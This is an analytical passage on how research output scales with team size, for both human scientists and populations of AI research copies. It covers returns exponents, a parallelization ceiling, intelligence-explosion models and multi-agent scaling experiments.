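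Limited reading time could produce this result. Suppose every researcher writes one paper a year and reads 200. In a field of 1,000 researchers, each person reads a fifth of the new papers. In a field of 100,000, each reads 0.2 percent. The average paper still gets 200 readers, but any two researchers will have read almost entirely different papers unless they concentrate on the famous ones. Because researchers need some common ground, they have good reason to concentrate on famous papers, which leaves less attention for new work.

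Faster reading would not necessarily solve the problem for research copies. If each copy read a hundred times as much as a person but also wrote a hundred times as much, it would read the same share of its field's output as a person does. A collective would need to write fewer reports for each hour of reading, or find a reliable way to select the important ones.

Careers and money may also keep fields focused on old topics. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* finds that biologists neglect promising genes that they could study with existing technology. Possible causes include the availability of earlier knowledge and laboratory materials, grant support and the career prospects of junior researchers. Even without careers to protect, AI copies would find it easier to work on a gene with a thousand earlier papers than on one with none. Harder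 problems may also explain some of the slowdown in large fields.

### Why scientists form teams anyway

Science relies more and more on groups despite these losses. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi reported in 2007 that teams were producing a growing share of research, including a growing share of highly cited work. Extra publicity may explain some of the citations, but it hardly explains why scientists in so many fields put up with the drawbacks of collaboration.

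The economist Benjamin Jones proposed an explanation he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, people need longer training before they can add to it. *Pandora's Box* (2023) lists this problem among the possible reasons for slowing innovation. People respond by learning a narrower field, and then need colleagues to supply the knowledge they lack.

Falling output per person is a poor argument for smaller teams when the work needs more skills than one person has. If a medical trial needs a surgeon, a chemist and a statistician, a team of three may waste a quarter of its time in meetings and still do work that none of its members could do alone. The rope experiments compared a group's effort with the sum of its members' solo efforts, and that comparison makes no sense when nobody can do the work alone.

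The burden of knowledge should be smaller for AI researchers that are copies of one model. Training gives every copy the same knowledge of surgery, chemistry and statistics, and the developer pays for that training once, however many copies it runs. A copy could therefore do some projects alone that would require a team of humans. Shared knowledge removes one of the main benefits of teams as well as some of their drawbacks, so a collective might do best with smaller teams than humans use. Copies could still gain from specialising in what they learn during a project, such as the quirks of one large codebase.

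### Which causes depend on being human

The table sorts the causes by whether they depend on people's motives, on their bandwidth (how fast they can read, communicate and learn) or on the structure of the task. Losses from motives need not affect copies. If copies have greater bandwidth, losses from bandwidth should become serious only in larger groups. Losses from the task's structure would remain unless copies found a different way to do the work.

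| Cause | Main evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort in a group | Ingham and colleagues: 86 percent of solo effort in sham groups of six. Mao and colleagues: about 30 percent less effort in the largest teams | Motives, though part of the second figure may be reading time |
| Poorly combined effort | Ingham and colleagues: real groups of six pulled at 78 percent, eight points below sham groups | Task and bandwidth |
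| Errors that accumulate when nobody checks the combined work | Mao and colleagues: pooled reports got worse beyond about eight hours of work | Task |
| Time spent reaching agreement | Almaatouq and colleagues: a similar delay at every level of difficulty | Bandwidth, and the lack of anyone with authority to decide |
| Answers that nobody can easily verify | *The Task Space*: groups did worse when people could not tell whether a solution would work | Task |
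| Few members contributing ideas | Xu and colleagues: tall teams were less novel, but the cause is uncertain | Motives and bandwidth |
| Difficulty sharing half-formed ideas | Lin and colleagues: scientists helped conceive research less often in remote teams | Bandwidth |
| Too many papers to read | Chu and Evans: new work struggled for attention in large fields | Bandwidth relative to output, and career motives |
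| Narrow expertise, which makes teams necessary | Jones's burden of knowledge | Bandwidth, because people learn slowly |

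## What theory predicts for a large population of research copies

Losses from human motives and slow human communication might shrink when every worker is a copy of one AI model, and some writers have argued that these losses would almost vanish. These writers explain why they expect copies to coordinate well but don't estimate how well. Economists have models that predict the rate of progress from the number of researchers, but they have had to set the key parameters mostly from data on people.

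### Why copies might coordinate better than people

The argument is older than today's language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

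Much of a superorganism's advantage would come from saving, copying and deleting its workers. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and start every short task with a fresh copy from the moment when it worked best. For a longer job, the employer would let the emulation learn what the job required before saving and copying it. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour. He expected more from experiments with training, in which an organisation tries different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest.

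Copies would also start with the same motives. Different experiences might later make their values diverge, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion before that happened. Shulman concluded that any number of copies could cooperate without laws to enforce their agreements.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed similar advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reference entry *Collective superintelligence* says he used that term for a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the benefits he expected from software: people could duplicate digital minds at will, the duplicates could have well-aligned goals, and some kinds of AI could share memories. Bostrom thought collectives would be especially good at tasks that divide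 into parts, and that people could improve collectives by organising them better as well as by adding members.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A firm with one excellent AI engineer could run a million copies with the same skills, judgement and tacit knowledge, and spread the cost of very deep training over all of them. It could also copy a team that already works well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once. If the managers were copies of the chief executive, they would have no private aims that conflicted with the firm's.

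Patel's boldest claim is that a central model could send out specialised copies and merge what they learn back into itself. The models would exchange internal representations instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He was describing future AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he was only 25 percent sure that firms would work roughly this way.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, was less impressed by such arguments. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replied that workers with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also be hard to merge into one mind that keeps all their adaptations, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thought contracts and property rights could provide most of the gains Shulman described,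 especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before being copied. He expected employers to fill whole occupations with copies of one intensively trained worker. He thought those copies would coordinate "a bit better", but saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

Hanson's objection applies to research copies even if they are perfectly loyal, because a copy can share the others' goal without knowing what they are doing.

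### Which advantages present models have

Today's models already have the advantages that come directly from copying. A laboratory can start thousands of copies with the same weights and the same context, which is the text and data available to a model while it works. Shulman's procedure for longer jobs also works. One agent can spend an hour reading a codebase, and the laboratory can then start fifty copies of it from that point. His remedy for drifting values is close to normal practice, since a new session begins with the original weights and has nothing from earlier sessions unless someone supplies it.

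But fresh starts also make it harder to accumulate knowledge, since copies usually have to write down their discoveries for others to read. In *GitSwarm* (2026), research agents save code and results in a shared repository for later agents to build on. The agents' work improved during research tasks lasting several hours, but the researchers caution that this does not show how much later agents benefited from earlier discoveries.

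A laboratory can also retrain a model on what its copies have learned, which is closer to Patel's proposal. It then has to fit adaptations to many different jobs into one set of weights, the difficulty Hanson raised. Exchanging internal representations also may not work better than writing. Patel suggests in a note that AI firms may want to keep communication in discrete symbols, because having to compress information can turn it into useful insight.

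Copying also does not remove the difficulty of dividing the work. *Agon* (2026) describes a system that runs many research projects at once with the same prompts and review procedures, so a new project needs no new workflow. But its designers found that running so many projects created their main orchestration problem, which was deciding what each part of the system should do next.

Copies therefore have a real advantage in training, and probably in motivation, but a much less certain one in combining what they learn.

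### What the returns exponent measures

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a standard formula for the growth rate of technology, *g*:

*g* = α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>.

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The effective research input is *S* raised to the power of λ, the returns exponent.

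With an exponent of 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers supply about 126 times the input, compared with about 16 times at 0.4. To get ten times the input, a laboratory needs about 27 times as many researchers at 0.7 and 316 times as many at 0.4.

The exponent is meant to capture duplicated work, among other losses, but duplication need not produce a constant exponent. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising ideas and each copy tests one at random. A hundred copies will test about 95 different ideas, a thousand will test about 632, and ten thousand will test nearly all of them. Going from a hundred copies to a thousand multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.82. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.6, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.20.

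If a coordinator gave each copy a different idea, 1,000 copies would test all 1,000 ideas. The exponent would be 1 up to that point and zero beyond it. An exponent measured in a small group may therefore be far too high for a large one. Better coordination can raise returns without removing the limit.

### How well human data support an exponent of 0.7

Other AI forecasters have borrowed the figure of 0.7 from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might take off. Later growth models use 0.6 and 0.75. None of these figures comes from measuring how AI researchers perform in groups of different sizes.

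Economists can use historical growth rates to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not each value separately. In the formula, technology grows at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, a ratio of 0.31. It estimates that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, which implies technology growth of about 1.3 percent a year. A λ of 1 and a β of 3.2 would give the same result.

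The choice greatly affects predictions for a sudden increase in researchers, though it hardly matters for explaining the past. The table applies the formula to a thousandfold increase, after which research effort keeps growing at 4.3 percent a year. Without the increase, technology would take about 52 years to double.

| Returns exponent (λ) | β that fits the same history | Immediate speed-up | Time for technology to double |
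|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 times | 10 weeks |
| 0.7 | 2.24 | 126 times | 1 year |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 16 times | 5 years |

In all three rows, technology eventually reaches about nine times the level it would otherwise have had, because the eventual gain depends only on the ratio. The historical record can therefore help estimate how far a thousand times as many researchers would advance a field, but not how long that would take.

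To estimate λ itself, researchers need to compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem with the same tools. The software records of Gote and colleagues come closer to this than growth statistics do and imply exponents between 0.48 and 0.80, but the teams worked on different problems.

The slow growth of human research is another reason for caution. At 4.3 percent a year, research effort takes about 160 years to grow a thousandfold, and people invent better ways of working together in the meantime. In an interview with Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Phil Trammell gave the example of the internet, which lets people with complementary skills collaborate across the world. A population of copies that grew a thousandfold in a year would have much less time to develop such tools, so its returns could be lower than the human record suggests.

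They could also be higher. Some duplication among human researchers occurs because rival firms hide their results from each other, and copies inside one laboratory would have no reason to do that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the number of effective researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, a nearly ten-million-fold increase. It calculates that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Applying any single exponent across such a range is a guess.

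### Faster copies compared with more copies

Doubling researchers' speed is worth more than doubling their number. A researcher who works twice as fast can do two people's work in the same week without dividing it or explaining it to anybody. Speed also helps with steps that must be done in order, where a second person would only wait.

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 1,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at ten times human speed. At an exponent of 0.7, the 1,000 copies supply the input of about 126 people. The 100 faster copies supply the input of 25 people working at ten times human speed, or about 250 people. At an exponent of 0.4, the 1,000 copies supply the input of about 16 people and the 100 faster copies that of about 63, so speed matters more when adding copies helps less.

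*Superintelligence 5* considers one exception, which is that a group can combine people with different knowledge and approaches. It expresses doubt that this favours groups in general, because one fast system could try different approaches in turn. That reply works only if the system can think in different ways, and a group of identical copies would need the same ability to supply different approaches.

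The calculation assumes that everything speeds up together, including experiments. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for training runs, thinking ten times as fast shortens the project by only 45 percent. Amodei's copies, which think at 10 to 100 times human speed, would soon spend nearly all their time waiting unless they found ways to get results from shorter runs.

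### The parallelization ceiling

With a constant exponent, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Even with an exponent of 0.4, a billion times as many researchers would supply about 4,000 times the input. Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible because, as in his robot factory, some steps have to happen in sequence however many researchers there are.

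Trying every possibility at once would not get around the problem. If each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that could store them all. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before they choose the next ones.

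Trammell therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that lets people or machines divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. It sets the parallelization ceiling, the largest amount of research effort that present tools and organisation can use at one time. Effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

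effective input = min(raw research input, parallelization ceiling).

If a laboratory runs a million copies but can use only 200,000 with its current tools, the other 800,000 add nothing to the rate of progress until the tools improve. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, as an example of a technology that raises the number of copies a laboratory can use. A faster chip is another, because it takes less time to run computations that must happen in order. Raising the limit on usable copies is itself a research problem, and the same limits apply to it.

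This limit is stronger than the one in the toy model of communication links. In that model, a manager could avoid most of the communication overhead by splitting a team into groups, but separate groups still count towards Trammell's ceiling. Ten thousand small teams are useful only if they can find different things to do and learn from one another's results.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than this ceiling has, because the human population grew slowly enough for ways of working together to keep up. If he is right, the historical record comes mostly from periods when the ceiling did not matter, so we can learn little from it about where the ceiling is.

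### Three cases for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds itself up. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more research copies, and those copies find still better algorithms. In the simplest models, the number of copies is proportional to algorithm quality, so *A* can replace *S* in the growth formula. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, so it rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same condition as λ/β > 1.

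The ratio of 0.31 for technology as a whole is far below this threshold, but the ratio for AI software seems to be higher. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months and concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it grew. In the conventional model, that implies a ratio above 1 and an explosion.

The estimate is uncertain even without a ceiling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates measure the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of copies a laboratory can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Computing power also grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress that economists attribute to better software may have come from more chips.

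Trammell accepts that an explosion without extra inputs is impossible if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If they have improved faster, he thinks the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. He distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. The conventional result survives.
2. It improves faster than the technological frontier advances, but more slowly than research inputs grow. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
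3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory starts with 10,000 copies and tools that could use up to 40,000, and its technology takes 12 months to double for the first time. Each doubling lets the same chips run four times as many copies, but the next doubling takes twice as much useful work. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the ceiling of 40,000 copies grows by a factor of 4, 2.5 or 2 with every doubling of technology.

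| Doubling | Copies running | Ceiling × 4 (case 1) | Ceiling × 2.5 (case 2) | Ceiling × 2 (case 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 40,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3rd | 160,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4th | 640,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5th | 2.6 million | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 6th | 10.2 million | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 7th | 41 million | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 |

In case 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that technology becomes infinite after 24 months. In case 2, this takes about 29 months, so the ceiling delays the explosion by less than half a year. In practice, some limit outside the model would take over before technology became infinite.

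In case 3, the population exceeds the number of copies the laboratory can use at the fourth doubling. By the seventh, the laboratory runs 41 million copies but can use only about 2.6 million of them. Its technology still doubles every three months, a sixteenfold improvement each year. In a model like this, progress can be several times faster than before automation even without an explosion.

The ceiling could also rise too slowly even for case 3. If it grew by only 50% with each doubling of technology, the doubling time would fall to about five months, then lengthen to seven months and then to more than nine.

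Trammell concedes that replacing people with AI could produce a large one-time jump in the ceiling, because copies can share what they know without years of education. He adds that the ceiling would remain finite, so a population that grows fast enough may still reach it.

That is true, but the size of the jump matters as much as the distinction between his cases. If the laboratory in the example started with a ceiling 16 times as high, progress in case 3 would keep accelerating until technology doubled in less than six days. Training runs that take weeks would almost certainly limit the pace of progress before then. A sceptic therefore needs to argue that the ceiling is low as well as that it exists.

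### Models of fast takeoff

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, along with an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth become infinite, a singularity, within six years.

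They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This does not fully answer Trammell, because his ceiling would remain after AI had automated every task. But their approach might be able to include that ceiling by treating tools for coordinating agents as another sector of research, which benefits from progress elsewhere and speeds it up in turn. Whether an explosion followed would then depend on how strongly research improves those tools, which nobody has measured.

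Forethought has considered two limits closer to Trammell's. Fixed computing power restricts how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought answers that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and could keep shortening them as progress accelerates. That is a good reply if laboratories use the gains to finish sooner, but they can also use them to train larger models in the same time, and to some extent they have to choose between the two.

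In later work for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their model limits how efficient software can eventually become but, like the other models Trammell criticises, does not limit how much research can usefully run at once. A low limit on parallel research would reduce their estimate. If that limit jumped far enough when research was automated, it might make no difference over a single year.

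If models learned to exchange internal states directly, as Patel expects, coordination might take very little of their time. The ceiling would then depend mainly on experiments that have to run in sequence. Trammell made a similar argument in his interview with Epoch AI. People lose time because communication between separate brains is slow, but developers might build one integrated mind four times as large instead of hiring four employees. In that case, a constant exponent taken from human research would be too pessimistic.

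### Better researchers instead of more researchers

A parallelization ceiling limits what a laboratory gains from more copies, but improving each copy's judgement can also speed up research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If so, models based on the number of researchers may underestimate the effect of making the copies more capable.

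*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives more weight to the number of researchers. In its model, efficiency gains act like population growth because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Greater capability raises the amount of research that AI could do but adds no researchers. Without efficiency gains, the population stays fixed and cannot sustain exponential growth. This result assumes that a more capable copy does not count as several less capable ones.

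The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes nearly the opposite assumption. It argues that better research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, could make AI progress accelerate by itself. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models choose experiments and reports the result as a multiplier on computing power. Among recent models, the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, which is a rate of about 0.151 per point. Under one condition *TasteVal* considers, AI could speed up algorithmic progress on its own if the rate exceeded 0.154.

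The two figures are so close that small errors could put the true rate on either side of the threshold. The comparison also assumes that AI directs all of a laboratory's experiments, and the benefit is smaller if people direct some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, 15 percent more research effort for each point on the index. Its rough calculation from the last two years of progress suggests the actual returns are lower, though it lists the effect of AI capabilities on research as unknown.

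This route would not require more copies, so even a low limit on how many copies are useful would not block it. But a copy with excellent research taste would still have to wait for the results of the experiments it chose.

### How an experiment could find the ceiling

These models take the returns exponent as given, and only Trammell's includes a ceiling. None of them measures how well a thousand research copies divide work, how often they repeat each other, or how long they wait for results. Trammell proposes an experiment that would start to fill this gap. Growing populations of agents would try to make NanoGPT train more efficiently, and experimenters would look for the point at which extra agents mainly duplicate work or add coordination costs.

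They would then improve the coordination tools and repeat the test to see how far that point moved. Repeating it matters most for his three cases, which differ in how fast the ceiling rises, not in where it starts. A single test with one set of tools could show that 500 agents are no better than 100, but not whether better tools would make 5,000 agents useful six months later.

He has also suggested studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If most of the improvements work independently, many agents could have found them at the same time. If each one helps only once another is in place, agents would probably have had to find them in sequence, however many were working.

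Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* on a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts could not agree whether automation is more likely to make AI progress accelerate or plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the participants held different assumptions about how AI research works. People could disagree about results from NanoGPT for the same reason. NanoGPT is small enough to train in minutes, so agents can try many ideas in a day, while a laboratory that trains the largest models may wait weeks for one result. If returns stopped growing at 100 agents on NanoGPT, people could reasonably expect the ceiling at such a laboratory to be lower, because each round takes longer, or higher, because a larger project has more parts to work on.

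## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents on short tasks

The agent experiments of 2025 and 2026 are smaller than the one Trammell proposes. Most use fewer than ten agents on tasks that take minutes or hours, and the largest team has 32 agents. Their results appear to conflict, since teams did 81 percent better than a single agent on one set of tasks and 70 percent worse on another.

The contradiction comes partly from the tasks and partly from how experimenters supplied computation for the extra agents. If a team shares a fixed amount of computation, each new agent leaves less for the others. When a laboratory adds a research copy along with the chips to run it, the other copies have as much computation as before.

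### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate in rounds until they agree.
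- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but members can also message each other.

The revised version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Teams usually had three agents, plus the lead if there was one. The nine models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every configuration had the same prompts and tools, and averaged 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per attempt.

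| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computing | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
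| WorkBench | Office work such as email | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best financial teams scored 63.1 percent. Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent.

The financial questions are easy to split among agents, since one can read news about regulation while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. PlanCraft tasks can hardly be split at all. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory.

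Because the budget was fixed, this waste left teams with fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If they spread 4,800 tokens evenly, the single agent has about 670 for each turn, the centralised team 170 and the hybrid team 110. Kim and colleagues estimate that turns grow with the number of agents raised to the power of 1.7, and conclude that with more than three or four agents, each can do too little reasoning. With ten agents, their formula predicts 157 turns, or about 30 tokens per turn.

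That is a good argument against splitting a fixed amount of thinking into ever smaller pieces. But it has little bearing on copies that each add their own computation, since each could think for as long as the single agent did. Three copies might still waste two copies' work on the stone wall, but they would have no obvious reason to fail more often than one.

The budgets may also not have been fully equal. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Presumably the matched budget covered reasoning but not all the messages that agents sent and reread.

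### What agents lose when they split the context

A single agent has everything it has read and done in one history, while an agent on a team has only its own part of that history and whatever the others send. Suppose one agent finds that a company has changed how it counts revenue, but passes on only the new revenue figure. A second agent then compares it with last year's figure and reports growth that never happened. Each agent did its own job properly, but neither knew that the second needed to know about the accounting change.

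Kim and colleagues call this loss a coordination tax and think it explains much of the damage on sequential tasks, but their own error counts don't fit that explanation very well. The rate at which agents failed to use a fact they had already established was between 16 and 25 percent for single agents and 24 percent for independent teams, but only 8 percent for centralised teams. A lead agent that reads everyone's reports apparently catches more omissions than the split creates, at least on these short tasks. Hybrid teams had misread messages and conflicting assignments in 12 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for centralised teams.

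### Errors that nobody checks

The study's error amplification factor estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The first figure does not mean that a team without a checker makes 17 times as many mistakes as one agent.

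Final failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed on 53 percent of tasks, centralised teams on 54 percent and independent teams on 63 percent, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. When Kim and colleagues used all their measurements together to predict scores, error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own.

The independent teams were also unusually badly organised, because the program that joined their answers did not take a vote. The amplification figures, like the pooled reports of typhoon damage, are a good reason to have somebody check the combined work, but they are not evidence that errors must grow as a collective gets larger.

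### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases.

It is hard to tell from six benchmarks whether the single agent's score explains how well teams do. The single agent's score on PlanCraft is above the threshold, but the tasks are sequential, which would be enough to explain why teams did badly. The single agent scored highest on WorkBench, yet decentralised teams gained 5.6 percent there.

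The statistical support is also weaker than it looks, because the 260 configurations come from only six sets of tasks and so are not independent observations. After Kim and colleagues correct for this, teams still clearly score higher where single agents score higher. But the tendency for extra agents to help less as the single agent's score rises is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.105).

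A check on three later models went moderately well. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone on BrowseComp-Plus and its best team gained only 7 percent, while two Gemini 3 models scored about 35 percent alone and gained around 40 percent with teams. But the formula for choosing a structure recommended hybrid teams for all three models, and these were never the best. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

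Even a reliable threshold would not limit research collectives. If a laboratory's agents became good enough to do a task alone, the laboratory could give each agent a separate task, or give the team a problem that single agents usually fail to solve.

### A test modelled on Brooks's law

Wu, Liang and Hu tested teams of up to 32 agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026). The teams built eight web applications, including a shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The researchers varied the number of agents but kept the roles and prompts the same. They used Kimi K2, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

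Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. The minimum came at six agents for a cinema booking system and close to eight for the other seven applications. Wu and colleagues call the team size at the minimum optimal and attribute the rise beyond it to coordination.

Tokens per agent are an odd quantity to minimise, because the customer pays for the whole team's tokens. Total tokens kept rising with team size, so a single agent used the fewest. Tokens per agent can still be lowest at eight agents if, for example, planning takes 64,000 tokens whatever the team size, each agent uses 10,000 for its own work, and communication takes 1,000 times the square of the number of agents.

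| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 8 | 208,000 | 26,000 |
| 32 | 1,408,000 | 44,000 |

The cost per agent falls at first only because more agents share the cost of planning. Eight agents would be a better choice than one only if they built a better application or finished it sooner, but Wu and colleagues do not report quality or speed for each team size. The rise beyond eight agents is more informative because it means total cost grew faster than the number of agents. Brooks would have expected this from communication between pairs of agents, but the researchers could not separate tokens used for communication from tokens used for the work itself.

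They also tried a version of Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists who rarely talk directly to each other. On five applications, it completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system that imitates the roles in a software company. The surgical team also took 136 seconds instead of 24 and used four times as many tokens, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work.

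The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closer. The surgical team completed 85.7 percent of the functions and Claude Code 82.0 percent, with almost equal token use. The surgical team took 214.5 seconds on average and Claude Code 159.7, but most of the difference comes from one inventory application, which took the team twice as long as Claude Code. On the other four applications, the team was about 6 percent slower. With only five applications and such small differences, the test gives little reason to prefer either arrangement. Wu and colleagues also did not test a larger surgical team, the case in which Brooks expected the arrangement to have an advantage.

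### Scores that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (June 2026), Li, Gu and colleagues had groups of one to eight agents discuss multiple-choice exam questions. All agents in a group ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, such as to be sceptical or to value precision. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the group's answer.

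This arrangement makes token use grow with the square of the group's size. Over three rounds, two agents write six messages, and if each message is written after reading all the earlier ones, that makes 15 readings in total. Four agents need 66 readings and eight need 276.

As the number of agents grew, accuracy with models of about 70 billion parameters often rose at first and then fell. Llama-3.1-70B scored 27 percentage points lower on reasoning questions with eight agents than with one. Models a tenth of the size got worse as the group grew, with no initial rise.

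Li and colleagues say that this rise and fall is a general law for well-functioning groups, but they count a group as well-functioning only if at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent. That condition excludes groups whose performance only declines as agents are added, which helps produce the pattern. They found a similar curve with a different discussion format, but there accuracy on algebra fell from 75 percent with five agents to 50 percent with six, which looks more like noise than the effect of adding one agent.

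To test whether long conversations caused the decline, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text. Accuracy still rose and then fell as groups grew, so they concluded that the cause was coordination, not length. In the padded conversations, groups running on Qwen2.5-72B answered 61 percent of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. The researchers asked only 17 questions, three times each, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. If so small a fall is real, length alone cannot explain it. But a model can ignore neutral text more easily than the arguments of seven other agents, so it may still have trouble with a large amount of relevant text. In one philosophy discussion, agents in medium-sized groups spent their turns apologising, praising one another and confusing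 two of Aristotle's concepts.

Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents and found that performance peaked at different sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. A peak at four or seven agents therefore depends on the model and the format, and should not be assumed to hold for copies of an AI researcher.

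An experiment from April is more favourable to large teams. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one, three, five and seven agents a memory that turned experience from earlier tasks into reusable procedures. The teams worked through 16 research tasks in sequence.

| Model | Task score, 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Increase in tokens, 1 to 7 agents |
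|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 61.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 75.7 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 5.0 times |

Seven agents beat one with three of the four models, and with all four on the study's measure of performance over the whole sequence, although the researchers emphasise that smaller teams sometimes beat larger ones. Half of that measure is a score for communication and planning, which is hard to interpret for an agent with nobody to talk to. Token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, not with its square, so quadratic growth results from making every agent read everything.

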